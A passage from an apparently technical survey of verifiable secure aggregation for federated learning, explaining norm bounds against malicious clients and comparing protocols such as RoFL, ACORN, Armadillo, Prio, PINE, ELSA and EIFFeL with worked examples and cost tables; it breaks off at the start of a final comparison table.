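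The favourable result for strong privacy is limited, because even a model that has learned nothing has zero generalization error, since it performs equally badly on old and new data. Heavy noise pushes training towards that state, and the 2023 lower bound on the training loss still applies, growing as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy budgets typically lie in the weak-privacy range, where the conflict persists. They suggest relaxing the assumptions, either with shared randomness as in CafCor or with cryptography that limits what a malicious client can send.

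## Proving that a hidden update is small

A norm bound limits how far malicious clients can move the average, whatever they send. Suppose $m$ clients have equal weights, $k$ of them are malicious, and the server counts only updates of length at most $B$. By the triangle inequality, the malicious clients' part of the average satisfies

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} u_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \lVert u_i\rVert \;\le\; \frac{kB}{m} .$$

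If $k$ of the $m$ clients are malicious and every update has norm at most $B$, the malicious clients can shift the average by at most $kB/m$ compared with a round in which they send zeros, or $2kB/m$ compared with one in which they send honest updates. These limits hold whether $B$ bounds the update's L2 length or its largest entry (the L-infinity norm). In the earlier example, 99 clients proposed +0.1 for a parameter, and one client pulled the average to −0.901 by sending −100. With an L-infinity bound of 0.2, the worst it can send is −0.2, which leaves the average at (9.9 − 0.2)/100 = 0.097.

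The limit applies to each round separately. If 1% of the clients in every round are malicious and push in the same direction, they can move the model by up to $10B$ over 1,000 rounds, though honest updates may counteract this. Late in training, honest updates point in nearly unrelated directions and largely cancel, so 100 of them with length $B$ average to a vector of length about $B/10$. Ten coordinated attackers among 100 clients can contribute a vector of the same length.

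The server also has to weight clients equally or cap the number of training examples a client can claim. FedAvg weights each client by that number, which the server can't check when updates are hidden. A client that claims a million examples would get almost all the weight.

The two kinds of norm bound also differ in strictness. If each entry is limited to $b$ in absolute value, an update with $\ell$ parameters can still have an L2 norm of $b\sqrt{\ell}$, which is $1000b$ for a million parameters. An L2 bound limits this norm directly, though it still allows a few large entries.

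### Choosing the bound

The simplest choice is a fixed bound $B$, but a suitable value depends on the model, the training settings and the clients' data. Honest updates also shrink as the model converges, so a bound that fits the first rounds gives an attacker more and more influence relative to honest clients. A bound that is too tight slows training because honest clients have to shorten their longer updates to fit.

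Lycklama and colleagues offer two ways to adjust the bound $B$ during training. If the server has suitable public data, it can compute an update on that data and use the update's length as a guide. Alternatively, the clients can report the lengths of their updates, and the server can set $B$ to a multiple of the median. Using the median itself would force half the clients to shorten their updates. The experiments used a multiple of 1.5, which gave bounds between 0.24 and 0.86 on handwritten digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 on small colour photographs.

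Clients can lie about the lengths of their updates, but the median limits the effect. If ten of 100 clients report very large values, the median moves from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the honest lengths. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that the reports need no cryptographic check. The server learns the length of every client's update, which they consider a marginal loss of privacy. For operators who disagree, they point to MPC protocols that approximate the median.

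### RoFL: a commitment for every parameter

RoFL enforces the bound with a single server. Each client first rounds its parameters to small integers (8 bits in the experiments). For a parameter $w$ it then sends two group elements,

$$\big(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r}\big),$$

where $r$ is the total mask that secure aggregation assigns to this client for this parameter. The first element is a commitment to $w$ of the kind described earlier, and it takes the place of the masked value.

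To get the sum, the server multiplies all the clients' first elements, which gives $g^{\sum w}h^{\sum r}$. It learns $\sum r$ from the unmasking step of secure aggregation, so it can divide out $h^{\sum r}$ to get $g^{\sum w}$. Nobody can compute logarithms in this group in general, but the sum of the clients' integers is small enough for the server to find by searching. For 262,000 parameters, the search takes 0.39 seconds.

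The second element, $g^r$, catches clients that cheat with their masks. In ordinary masking, adding 40 to a mask changes the sum exactly as much as adding 40 to the update, so a proof about the update alone would not stop this cheating. Proving that each client derived its masks correctly would take too much computation, because the proof would have to cover every key agreement and every step of the random generator. RoFL instead checks only that the clients' masks cancel. In the three-client example, the total masks are 98, 55 and 47, which sum to 200, or 0 modulo 100. In a toy group whose exponents wrap at 100, the server computes $g^{98}\cdot g^{55}\cdot g^{47} = g^{0}$, the expected result. If client 2 used 95 instead of 55, the product would be $g^{40}$, and the server would abandon the round and start another with different clients. Each client also proves that it used the same $r$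 in both elements.

For an L-infinity bound, the client proves that every committed parameter lies in the permitted range. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that merges the range proofs for all $\ell$ parameters into one. With $b$-bit ranges, the merged proof has $2(\log_2 b + \log_2 \ell) + 4$ group elements. For 8-bit ranges and 262,144 parameters, that is 46 elements, or about 1.5 KB. But the client must also send the two group elements for each parameter and the proof that they share the same $r$, which together take 192 bytes per parameter. The whole upload is 51 MB, 48 times the size of the unprotected update.

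### The L2 bound and wraparound

An L2 bound depends on all the parameters together, so the client commits to the square of each one as well. To show that the second commitment really contains the square, it uses the fact that raising the first commitment to the power $w$ gives

$$(g^{w}h^{r})^{w} = g^{w^2}h^{rw},$$

a commitment to $w^2$. The server multiplies the commitments to the squares to get a commitment to their sum, and the client proves that this sum is below $B^2$.

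Checking only the sum of squares would not be safe, because exponents wrap around at the size of the group. Suppose they wrap at 101 and the sum of squares may be at most 25, so an update's length may be at most 5. The update (3, 4) passes because 9 + 16 = 25. The update (10, 1) also passes, because 100 + 1 = 101 wraps to 0, even though this update is about twice as long as the bound allows.

RoFL therefore also bounds each entry by $B$. This doesn't exclude any honest update within the length limit, since a single entry above $B$ already makes an update too long. The entry 10 now fails the check. The squares of two entries of at most 5 add up to at most 50, so the sum cannot wrap. The squares of five such entries could add up to 125 and wrap, but in a real group the exponents wrap only at a number of about 250 bits, far above any sum of permitted squares.

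The extra commitments raise the upload for 262,000 parameters from 51 to 75 MB. They barely change the computing time, because the range proofs take up most of it in either case.

### Checking a random sample of parameters

To save time on the L-infinity bound, the server can ask for range proofs on a random sample of parameters. It chooses the sample only after the clients have sent their commitments, so they can no longer change the parameters. If $v$ of the $\ell$ parameters violate the bound and the server checks $s$ of them, the chance that it misses every violation is

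$$\binom{\ell - v}{s}\Big/\binom{\ell}{s} \;\approx\; \Big(1-\frac{v}{\ell}\Big)^{s} .$$

If 1% of the entries violate the bound and the server checks 500 at random, the chance that it misses every violation is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. For a given fraction of violations, the number of checks required hardly depends on the size of the model. But if only one entry in a million is too large, a server that makes 500 checks will miss it 99.95% of the time.

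Lycklama and colleagues assume that a useful attack has to exceed the bound in at least 0.5% of the parameters, and they accept one missed attack in 100 million. The formula then gives about 3,700 checks. For 262,000 parameters, the client's time fell from 154 to 9 seconds and the server's time per client fell from 19 to 3 seconds. The upload size stayed about the same.

The 0.5% figure rests on experiments with backdoor attacks. One of these was adapted to the sampling, and it needed violations in more than 2% of the parameters. Lycklama and colleagues concede that an attack through very few parameters remains possible, though they think it would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) disagree in *ACORN*, where they object to another protocol that samples entries because changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model. RoFL's experiments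 do not settle this, since ruining a model is easier than planting a backdoor in it. With sampling, the limit $kB/m$ no longer holds for every update.

Checking only a sample of entries does not work for L2 bounds. If exponents wrap at 101 and the length limit is 5, the squared entries of the update (5, 5, 5, 6) add up to 111, which wraps to 10 and falls below the squared limit of 25. Only the last entry breaks the limit on single entries, and a server that samples a few entries will probably miss it. In a large model, one such entry could make an otherwise arbitrary update look short. RoFL therefore checks every entry when it enforces an L2 bound.

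### ACORN: one commitment for the whole update

ACORN removes most of RoFL's traffic by committing to the whole update at once. With a separate public group element $g_j$ for each parameter, the client computes

$$C = h^{r}\, g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_\ell^{x_\ell},$$

which takes 32 bytes however long the update is. A second commitment of the same kind covers the client's masks. The masked update itself travels as ordinary numbers, and the client packs several entries into each. With two decimal digits per entry, for example, it can pack 5 and 8 into 508. Packed numbers add up correctly as long as no entry overflows its slot. If a client put 150 in the right-hand slot, it would add 1 to its neighbour.

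Each client therefore proves that its masked numbers match the two commitments, that every entry fits its slot, and that the update is within the norm bound. The clients also jointly prove that their committed masks add up to the key the server uses to unmask the sum. Each client answers a challenge from the server separately, and the server combines the answers, so the clients don't need to communicate with one another.

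The range proof uses squares instead of bits. A whole number $x$ lies between 0 and 15 exactly when $x(15-x)$ is not negative. The client multiplies this product by 4 and adds 1, because any non-negative result of that form is a sum of three squares. For $x = 5$, the result is $4 \cdot 5 \cdot 10 + 1 = 201 = 14^2 + 2^2 + 1^2$. For $x = 20$, the result is $-399$, which cannot be a sum of squares because it is negative.

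Modulo the size of the group, however, −399 is a large positive number, and squares that wrap around could add up to it. The client therefore also has to prove that its numbers are too small to wrap. This is another bound on size, but it can be very loose, so Bell and colleagues use an efficient approximate proof based on random combinations of the entries. With 262,000 parameters, its result may be off by a factor of more than two million, which does no harm when the exponents wrap only above $2^{250}$.

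The client now has an equation for every parameter. It combines them by giving each a random weight and proves only the weighted sum. The sum includes every equation, and if even one is false, the sum is almost certainly false too. For a million parameters, the chance that it holds by accident is below $2^{-200}$.

ACORN also proves the L2 bound without a commitment for every square. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so the client finds four numbers whose squares add up to the difference between $B^2$ and the squared length of its update. For the update (3, 4) and $B = 6$, the difference is $36 - 25 = 11 = 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$. If the update is longer than $B$, the difference is negative and cannot be a sum of squares. An approximate proof again rules out wraparound.

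With ACORN, 16-bit entries and 500 clients, a client with 262,144 parameters uploads 0.84 MB and computes for 76 seconds on one laptop thread. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower. On RoFL's four training tasks, ACORN's checks raised traffic by at most 5% over secure aggregation without checks.

### When one cheating client stops the round

These figures are for ACORN-detect, a version that can only detect cheating. If any proof fails, the server aborts the round, and if the masks do not add up, it cannot tell which client is responsible. A single malicious client can therefore stop a round. If 1% of the population is malicious and the server picks 500 clients at random, more than 99% of rounds include at least one malicious client.

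A second version, ACORN-robust, removes the cheating clients and still computes the sum. Clients that share a mask, called neighbours, both commit to it, so the server can detect when their commitments differ. To prevent two malicious neighbours from agreeing on a false mask, clients make some commitments before they know who their neighbours are. The server then excludes cheaters over a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues did not benchmark this version.

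Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, put the number of rounds at 9 to 13 for 500 to 2,000 clients with 1–10% of them malicious. The server has to wait for slow phones in every round, and more rounds make each wait longer. If a protocol tolerates 10% dropouts overall, it can lose about 3.3% of clients per round over three rounds, but only 1% per round over ten.

### Armadillo: three rounds and a committee

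Armadillo needs three rounds whatever the number of clients. It replaces the masks that clients share in pairs with a separate short key for each client. Client $i$ encrypts its update $x_i$ as

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i \pmod q ,$$

where $A$ is a public matrix, $s_i$ is the client's secret key, $e_i$ is a little random noise and $\Delta$ is a scaling factor large enough to keep the noise from affecting the result. The key has 256 numbers, while the update may have many thousands. Without the key, $y_i$ looks random, by a standard assumption about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

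For the example clients with updates 5, 8 and 4, let $q = 1000$, $\Delta = 20$ and $A = 123$, where $A$ is a single number in this example.

| Client | Key | Noise | Update | Encrypted value (mod 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 861 + 1 + 100 = 962 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 492 + 2 + 160 = 654 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 | 4 | 1107 − 1 + 80 → 186 |

The encrypted values add up to 1802, which is 802 modulo 1000. The keys add up to 20, and 123 · 20 = 2460, which is 460 modulo 1000. The server subtracts 460 from 802 to get 342, then divides by 20 and rounds to get 17, the sum of the updates. It needs only the sum of the keys, and it can drop a client by leaving that client out of both sums, with no mask left over.

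A committee of 512 clients, drawn at random from the whole population, supplies the sum of the keys. In the first round, each client sends the server its encrypted update and encrypted shares of its key for the committee. It also sends proofs that it encrypted correctly, that the noise and the update are within their bounds, and that the shares are of the key it used. The server discards clients whose proofs fail.

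In the second round, each committee member decrypts its shares and checks them against the clients' commitments. If a client sent it a false share, the member complains and proves what the ciphertext contained, so a malicious member cannot get an honest client expelled by inventing a complaint. The server removes the clients proven to have sent false shares and tells the whole committee which ones it removed, because the sum of the shares is meaningful only if all members add shares from the same clients.

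In the third round, each member adds up its shares for the remaining clients and sends the total to the server. The totals are points on one curve, which the server uses to work out the sum of the keys. The server can correct false totals as long as it receives at least 332 totals plus two more for every false one. Up to 76 members can pool their shares without learning anything about a client's key.

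Ma and colleagues calculate that a committee of 512 members can do its job, except with probability $2^{-52}$, if at most 5% of the population is malicious and at most 5% drops out. If both limits are raised to 10%, the committee needs 832 members. In simulated runs with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. The ACORN-robust times combine simulated network delays with Ma and colleagues' estimate of the clients' computing time, because no measured implementation was available.

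All of this assumes a semi-honest server. A malicious one could attach a false commitment to an honest client's share and learn the share from the resulting complaint. RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to hide updates even from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues doubt that anyone has proved it. The usual security proof for masking replaces the masks after the server has seen the masked updates, which is impossible once commitments have fixed the masks, unless the proof can use a trapdoor to reopen the commitments. This is an objection to the proof and does not amount to an attack. Bell and colleagues say that the full version of their paper contains a formal proof for ACORN-detect. Until cryptographers settle the matter, an operator should count on privacy only against a semi-honest server.

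### The costs compared

The table lists measured costs for the largest updates that have complete figures. The RoFL and ACORN measurements date from 2023 or earlier. Ma and colleagues counted the rounds, using a corrected version of ACORN-detect.

| | RoFL | ACORN-detect | Armadillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 262,000 | 262,000 | about 16,000 |
| Bound | L-infinity | L-infinity | L2 and L-infinity |
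| Rounds of communication | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Upload per client | 51 MB | 0.84 MB | 0.66 MB |
| Proofs within the upload | about 34 MB | about 2 KB | about 43 KB, with commitments |
| Client time | 154 s (9 s with sampling) | 76 s | 15 s |
| Server time per client | 19 s (3 s with sampling) | 0.3 s | 0.015 s |
| Hardware | Cloud machine with 16 virtual processors | One thread of an Intel i7 laptop | Apple M4, one thread for the client and eight for the server |
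| Malicious clients | A false mask aborts the round | Tested with settings for 10%, but any failed check aborts the round | Up to 5%, and the server still gets the sum |

A client takes about 0.6 milliseconds per parameter in RoFL, 0.3 in ACORN and 0.9 in Armadillo, which checks both norms and the noise, but the hardware and update lengths differ too much to rank the three by speed. The traffic comparison is more reliable because it does not depend on the machine. A client uploads about 195 bytes per parameter in RoFL, 41 in Armadillo and 3.2 in ACORN. ACORN uses the fewest resources when no client cheats, and Armadillo is the only one of the three that both has measurements and keeps working when clients cheat.

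RoFL can shorten training by having the server start the next round while it verifies the proofs from the last one. If a proof fails, the server goes back one round. Overlapping the two steps cut training time by 39% for an image model with 273,000 parameters and by 18% for a text model with 818,000.

The proofs in all three protocols rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but a large quantum computer could compute them efficiently. Bell and colleagues suggest switching to lattice-based proofs, which might also reduce the client's work. Replacing only the masks with lattice encryption made the checks slower, because the client then has to prove that its noise is small. In ACORN, generating the proofs for 65,536 entries took 26 seconds instead of 19. In RoFL, the fastest lattice variant took 208 seconds instead of 5.5 for 8,192 entries.

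### Larger models

The computation needed for the proofs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. ACORN's client needed 296 seconds for about a million 16-bit parameters. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would take a laptop thread about eight hours per round, and one with 7 billion would take 23 days and require a 22 GB upload. With 500 clients and half a million parameters, ACORN's verification ran out of memory on the 16 GB test laptop, though the server can split the proofs into smaller batches. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and tested it on updates of up to about 16,000 entries. They leave large language models out of scope because they consider training them by federated learning generally impractical.

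Proofs lengthen a round by a smaller factor when clients spend longer training. In ACORN's tests, an L-infinity check made a round 21 times as long for an image model with 62,000 parameters, which a client trained in under a second. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, the check made a round only 1.8 times as long, because training already took 284 seconds.

The alternative is to send fewer parameters. Lycklama and colleagues train the model in a random subspace. The clients keep the starting model $w_0$ and a matrix $P$ fixed and train only a short vector $v$, which gives the full model $w = w_0 + Pv$. The columns of $P$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $P^\top P$ is the identity and

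$$\lVert Pv\rVert^2 = v^\top P^\top P v = \lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

A proof that a client's change to $v$ has a small L2 length therefore shows that its change to the full model has an equally small L2 length, though the largest entries of the two changes can differ. A malicious client gains nothing by ignoring the subspace, because the server accepts only short vectors and multiplies their sum by $P$ itself.

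| Full parameters | Trained parameters | Accuracy with L2 proofs, full | Accuracy with L2 proofs, subspace | Time per round, full | Time per round, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 97% | 131 s | 26 s |
| 62,000 | 12,000 | 60% | 58% | 280 s | 53 s |
| 273,000 | 40,000 | 85% | 82% | 2,250 s (extrapolated) | 208 s |

These RoFL results, with 48 clients, show savings of five to eleven times at a loss of two or three points of accuracy. That is useful for a model of this size but far too little for one with billions of parameters. The matrix is also a problem because it has 11 billion entries for the largest model in the table, so clients must generate it from something more compact.

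Adapters reduce the number of parameters much further. An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a large pretrained model, whose own parameters stay fixed. In low-rank adaptation, a common form, the change to a weight matrix is a product $UV$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Adapting 64 such matrices takes 4.2 million parameters. At ACORN's measured rate, the proof would take about 20 minutes on a laptop thread or about an hour on a phone, and would require an upload of about 13 MB. Hospitals or banks could accept that in each round, but few phone users would.

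The norm bound needs care here, because it applies to $U$ and $V$ and not to their product. If a client changes them by $\delta U$ and $\delta V$, the weight matrix changes by

$$(U+\delta U)(V+\delta V) - UV = \delta U\, V + U\, \delta V + \delta U\, \delta V .$$

The same small $\delta U$ does more damage when $V$ is large, so a fixed bound on the adapter becomes weaker as the adapter grows. One remedy is to hold $V$ fixed, with perpendicular rows of length 1, and train only $U$. The change is then $\delta U\,V$, which has the same length as $\delta U$, so the limit of $kB/m$ holds for the weight matrix itself. This also halves the number of trained parameters and the proving time, but it gives the adapter less freedom to fit the clients' data.

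## Checking secret-shared updates

Proofs for a single server take a lot of computation because the server holds the numbers it must check only as commitments, which require slow group arithmetic. Two servers that each hold a secret share of an update can check it with ordinary additions and multiplications modulo a prime. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) introduced the kind of proof this requires in *Prio*. They designed it for collecting statistics such as counts and averages, but it also works on model updates.

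As in the earlier two-server example, a Prio client sends each server a random part of every entry. Using only its own parts, each server can add hidden numbers or multiply them by public constants. But any useful validity check also has to multiply hidden numbers together. The client knows all the numbers, so it does these multiplications itself, sends the servers parts of the results, and proves that the results are correct.

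### A proof for a single bit

A range check again works by proving that each bit $x$ of an entry is 0 or 1. This is true exactly when $x(x-1) = 0$, which takes one multiplication to check. Suppose $x = 1$ and all arithmetic is modulo 101.

The client draws two random numbers, 3 and 5. It chooses a line $f$ that has the value 3 at $t = 0$ and the first factor, $x = 1$, at $t = 1$. A second line $g$ has the value 5 at $t = 0$ and the second factor, $x - 1 = 0$, at $t = 1$. It then multiplies the two:

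$$f(t) = 3 - 2t, \qquad g(t) = 5 - 5t, \qquad h(t) = f(t)\,g(t) = 15 - 25t + 10t^2 .$$

The value $h(1)$ is the product $x(x-1)$. The client also draws a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. It sends everything in two parts.

| | Client's value | Server A's part | Server B's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 40 | 62 |
| $f(0)$ | 3 | 90 | 14 |
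| $g(0)$ | 5 | 30 | 76 |
| Coefficients of $h$ | 15, 76, 10 | 50, 9, 93 | 66, 67, 18 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 20, 30, 95 | 73, 25, 43 | 48, 5, 52 |

The servers draw a random test point, say 4, only after this. Two values determine a line, and each server holds parts of $f(0)$ and $f(1) = x$, so it can work out its part of $f(4)$. It does the same for $g(4)$ and $h(4)$. The servers then check whether $f(4)\,g(4) = h(4)$ by testing whether $4\,(f(4)\,g(4) - h(4)) = 0$.

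To multiply $f(4)$ by $4g(4)$ without revealing either, they use the triple. They jointly publish $f(4) - a = 76$ and $4g(4) - b = 11$, which reveal nothing because $a$ and $b$ are random. Each server can then compute its part of

$$f(4)\cdot 4g(4) = (a + 76)(b + 11) = c + 76b + 11a + 76\cdot 11$$

and subtract four times its part of $h(4)$. Server A gets 13 and server B gets 88, which add up to 101, or 0. Finally, they exchange their parts of $h(1)$, 51 and 50, which also add up to 0. They have now verified that $x$ is a bit.

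Server A has only its own column of random numbers and four numbers from server B: 57, 75, 88 and 50. The first two are B's parts of the published differences, which $a$ and $b$ mask. Server A could have computed the last two itself, because a valid update makes both totals 0.

Suppose a client sends 7 instead of a bit. The product is $7 \cdot 6 = 42$, so with a correct $h$ the servers find $h(1) = 42$ and reject the update. If the client lowers $h$ by 42 everywhere, $h(1)$ becomes 0, but $f(t)\,g(t) - h(t)$ is then 42 at every point. A false value for $c$ could cancel this constant error, so the servers multiply the difference by the test point $r$. The error becomes $42r$, which a constant can cancel at only one of the 101 possible points, and the client has to pick that constant before the servers draw $r$.

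One test of this kind covers a whole update. If the update requires $M$ multiplications, $f$ and $g$ each pass through $M$ further points instead of one, and a cheating client escapes detection with probability at most $(2M+1)/p$, where $p$ is the prime. Checking the bits of a million 16-bit entries takes 16 million multiplications, so with a prime near $2^{128}$ this bound is about $2^{-103}$.

### When a server cheats

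Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that, as long as at least one server is honest, a malicious server learns nothing about an honest client's valid data beyond what the final sum reveals, even if it controls many other clients. But a malicious server can falsify the result. If server B is malicious, it can make the servers reject an honest client by adding 1 to its last message, or make any update pass by waiting for A's messages and sending a reply that makes the totals 0. It can also add any number to the final sum.

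The sum is therefore correct only if all the servers are honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this because a system has few servers and their administrators are known, so the other administrators can expel a server that misbehaves. In federated learning, an operator who brings in a second organisation to protect clients' privacy also has to trust it not to damage the model.

Prio's servers exchange only a few hundred bytes to check each client, however long its vector is. In the original tests, with five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while conventional zero-knowledge proofs were 267 times slower. The main drawback is that the client's upload grows with the number of multiplications in the check.

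### PINE: a random test for wraparound

An L2 bound requires only one multiplication per entry to compute the squares. Most of the overhead comes from preventing wraparound, which is usually done by checking the range of every entry, as in RoFL. With secret-shared updates, this check requires the client to send every bit of every entry as a separate number modulo the prime. Each bit then takes up as much space as a whole entry, so the upload grows at least sixteenfold.

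*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) avoids these range checks. The servers first check that the sum of the update's squared entries, modulo a prime $q$, is at most $B^2$. An update that passes is either short enough or has a true sum of squares of at least $q$, which is vastly larger than $B^2$. A rough measurement can therefore tell the two cases apart.

For this measurement, each entry $x_i$ is multiplied by a random $Z_i$, which is 0 half the time and otherwise $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. The average square of the total is half the squared length of the update:

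$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i Z_i x_i\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2 .$$

With $B = 2^{15}$ and $q$ near $2^{64}$, the typical total is at most about 23,000 for a valid update and at least 3 billion for one that wraps. The client only has to prove that this total is small, instead of proving that every entry is small.

In the earlier example, with a length limit of 5 and wraparound at 101, the squared entries of the update (10, 1) sum to 101, which wraps to 0, so the update passes the first check. Suppose the random total may be at most 8 in absolute value. The valid update (3, 4) always passes, because its total cannot exceed 7 in absolute value. The update (10, 1) produces a total of at least 9 in absolute value unless $Z_1 = 0$, so a single test catches it half the time.

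Rothblum and colleagues prove that any update that wraps around passes a single test with probability at most one half, even when totals also wrap around. The client therefore repeats the test many times. A valid update occasionally fails too, and if the servers saw which tests it failed, they would learn something about it. To prevent this, the client uses hidden bits to mark a quarter of the tests for the servers to ignore, and proves that it has marked exactly that many.

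An update that wraps would then have to pass at least three quarters of $r$ tests. The probability of this is at most $e^{-r/8}$, so about 280 tests bring it below $2^{-50}$. An honest client has to give up if more than a quarter of its tests fail, but suitable settings make this just as unlikely.

The client must not know the random signs when it chooses its update. Waiting for the servers to send them would take an extra round, so the client derives them by hashing the parts it sends. This lets a malicious client try out many updates in private until one passes. If each attempt has a $2^{-50}$ chance of passing, the chance that at least one of a trillion attempts passes is only about 0.1%.

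Rothblum and colleagues calculate that their check adds 22% to the upload for 10,000 parameters, 3.2% for 100,000 and 0.5% for a million. The earlier method adds more than 1,500% in each case. For a million parameters, where the upload is 8 MB, their check adds 39 KB and the earlier method adds 120 MB. These figures cover traffic but not running time. With 280 tests, each server must do about 140 million additions per client for a model of this size.

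### ELSA: randomness from the client

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the servers' computation instead. Its two servers run the check themselves by MPC, and the client supplies the random numbers that make this fast.

The client splits each bit of its update into two bits, one for each server, which are equal if the original is 0 and different if it is 1. The servers accept only a fixed number of bits per entry, which automatically limits the size of each entry. They then convert each bit to an ordinary hidden number using

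$$x = x_A + x_B - 2\,x_A x_B ,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the servers' two bits. They compute the product by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party receives one of two messages and the sender does not learn which.

To check the L2 bound, the servers have to square every entry of the update. The client sends them secret shares of a random number $a$ and of $a^2$. To square a hidden entry $z$, the servers publish $e = z - a$ and use $z^2 = a^2 + 2ea + e^2$. For example, if $z = 4$ and $a = 7$, they publish $-3$, and the formula gives $49 - 42 + 9 = 16$.

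A malicious client could send a false square, so the servers use up a second pair, $\hat a$ and its square, to check the first. They draw a random $t$, publish $e = ta - \hat a$, and test whether

$$t^2 a^2 - 2tea + e^2 - \hat a^2 = 0 .$$

With $a = 7$, $\hat a = 5$ and $t = 3$, they publish 16 and get $441 - 672 + 256 - 25 = 0$. If the client had claimed that $7^2 = 50$, the result would have been 9, which is $t^2$. To hide the error, the client would have had to falsify $\hat a^2$ by exactly $t^2$ before it knew $t$.

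A malicious server is more dangerous here than in Prio, because the servers exchange many more messages about each update. While multiplying two bits, it can introduce an error that reaches the final sum only if the other server's bit is 1, so the sum reveals that bit.

ELSA prevents this by having the client predict every message that the servers should exchange about its update. The client can do this because it knows its own bits and the randomness involved. It sends both servers a short fingerprint of these messages, and the honest server compares the fingerprint with the messages it has actually seen. If they don't match, the honest server drops the client's update before either server learns the result of any check. A malicious client gains nothing by sending a false fingerprint, since this only removes its own update.

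A malicious server can still corrupt the sum or undermine the norm bound. It could also try to exclude every client but one and read that client's update from the sum, so the honest server refuses to reveal a sum of too few updates. Protecting privacy against a malicious server adds 7–25% to the running time.

With 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and a limit on each 32-bit entry, ELSA took 7 seconds for the clients and 4 seconds for the servers, compared with 15 and 49 seconds for Prio. Clients uploaded 52 MB with ELSA and 59 MB with Prio, but each ELSA server sent 1.3 GB to the other, while each Prio server sent about 5 KB. ELSA's two servers therefore need a fast connection to each other. Clients with slow connections can let the servers generate the random numbers, but the servers then do more work.

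For an L2 bound on 273,000 8-bit parameters with 48 clients, ELSA took 7.3 seconds and RoFL took 2,229. Rathee and colleagues could not get RoFL's code to run, so they took its time from the RoFL paper, which used similar machines. RoFL needs only one server while ELSA needs two, which explains part of the gap.

Later protocols build on this design. *SeaFlame* (2025) keeps the two servers and aims to reduce communication. *AlphaFL* offers stronger security against malicious parties and includes L-infinity and L2 checks. It takes 25–79% longer to run than ELSA but uses less communication.

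Two servers that hold additive shares have no redundancy. If one reports a false total, the sum is wrong, and no one can tell from the totals alone which server was at fault. *Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, 2024) extends the approach to more than two servers. The paper describes its protocol as the first multi-server protocol to keep updates private and still deliver a correct result when some participants are malicious.

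### EIFFeL: clients check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) needs only one server because the clients do the work of the other servers. It replaces Prio's additive parts with Shamir shares, which provide the redundancy that additive parts lack. Suppose the secret is 5 and four clients hold the shares 8, 11, 14 and 17, which are the values of $5 + 3x$ at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$. If the second client reports 40 instead of 11, the other three points still lie on that line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. The server can therefore recover the secret despite the false share.

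A round with $n$ clients, of which at most $m$ are malicious, has four steps.

1. The clients publish their keys, and the server publishes the validity check.
2. Each client splits its update and a Prio-style proof into shares, any $m+1$ of which determine the secret. It encrypts one share for each other client and publishes values against which the recipients can check their shares.
3. The clients check their shares and report false ones. The server then announces a random test point, each client computes its share of every other client's test result, and the server reconstructs the results and rejects updates that fail.
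4. Each client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the total to the server, which reconstructs the sum.

Malicious clients could accuse an honest one of sending false shares. If more than $m$ clients accuse the same client, at least one accuser is honest, so the server expels the accused. If $m$ or fewer do, each accuser must publish the share it received so that everyone can check it. This does not endanger an honest client's privacy, because only malicious clients accuse it, and they already know the shares they publish.

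The server might also wrongly reject a client. All shares of the test results are public, so the client can prove that its update passed, and the other clients then abort the round. This keeps an honest client's update private even from a malicious server. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trust the server to enforce the check, since accepting bad updates would only harm the server's own model.

The server can correct $m$ false shares among $n-1$ if $3m < n-1$, so with 100 clients it can tolerate 32 malicious ones. If between a third and a half of the clients are malicious, EIFFeL can still detect invalid updates but not remove them. Clients that go offline during the check also count as malicious, so dropouts reduce the number of actual attackers the server can tolerate.

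EIFFeL can run any check on a single update, provided the check can be written as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications and the check's settings are public. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested a norm bound and three checks that compare the update with a public reference. The server can change the check every round or combine several checks.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation and communication, because every client receives and checks a share of every entry of every other client's update. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round with 1,000 parameters took 2.4 seconds, and each client transferred 13 MB. With 10,000 parameters, a round took 20.5 seconds, and each client transferred 132 MB. With 250 clients, a round with 1,000 parameters took 10.4 seconds.

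For larger models, the clients first compress their updates by random projection, which replaces the entries with a smaller number of random combinations of them. Compressing 273,000 parameters to 10,000 lowered accuracy on small colour photographs by about 7%. Without compression, each client would transfer about 3.6 GB per round.

### Choosing between the protocols

The table compares the four protocols whose costs are known. All four reveal the sum and whether each update passed. The traffic figures for Prio and ELSA are for 32-bit entries with a limit on each entry, and the figure for EIFFeL is for 100 clients.

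| | Prio | PINE | ELSA | EIFFeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
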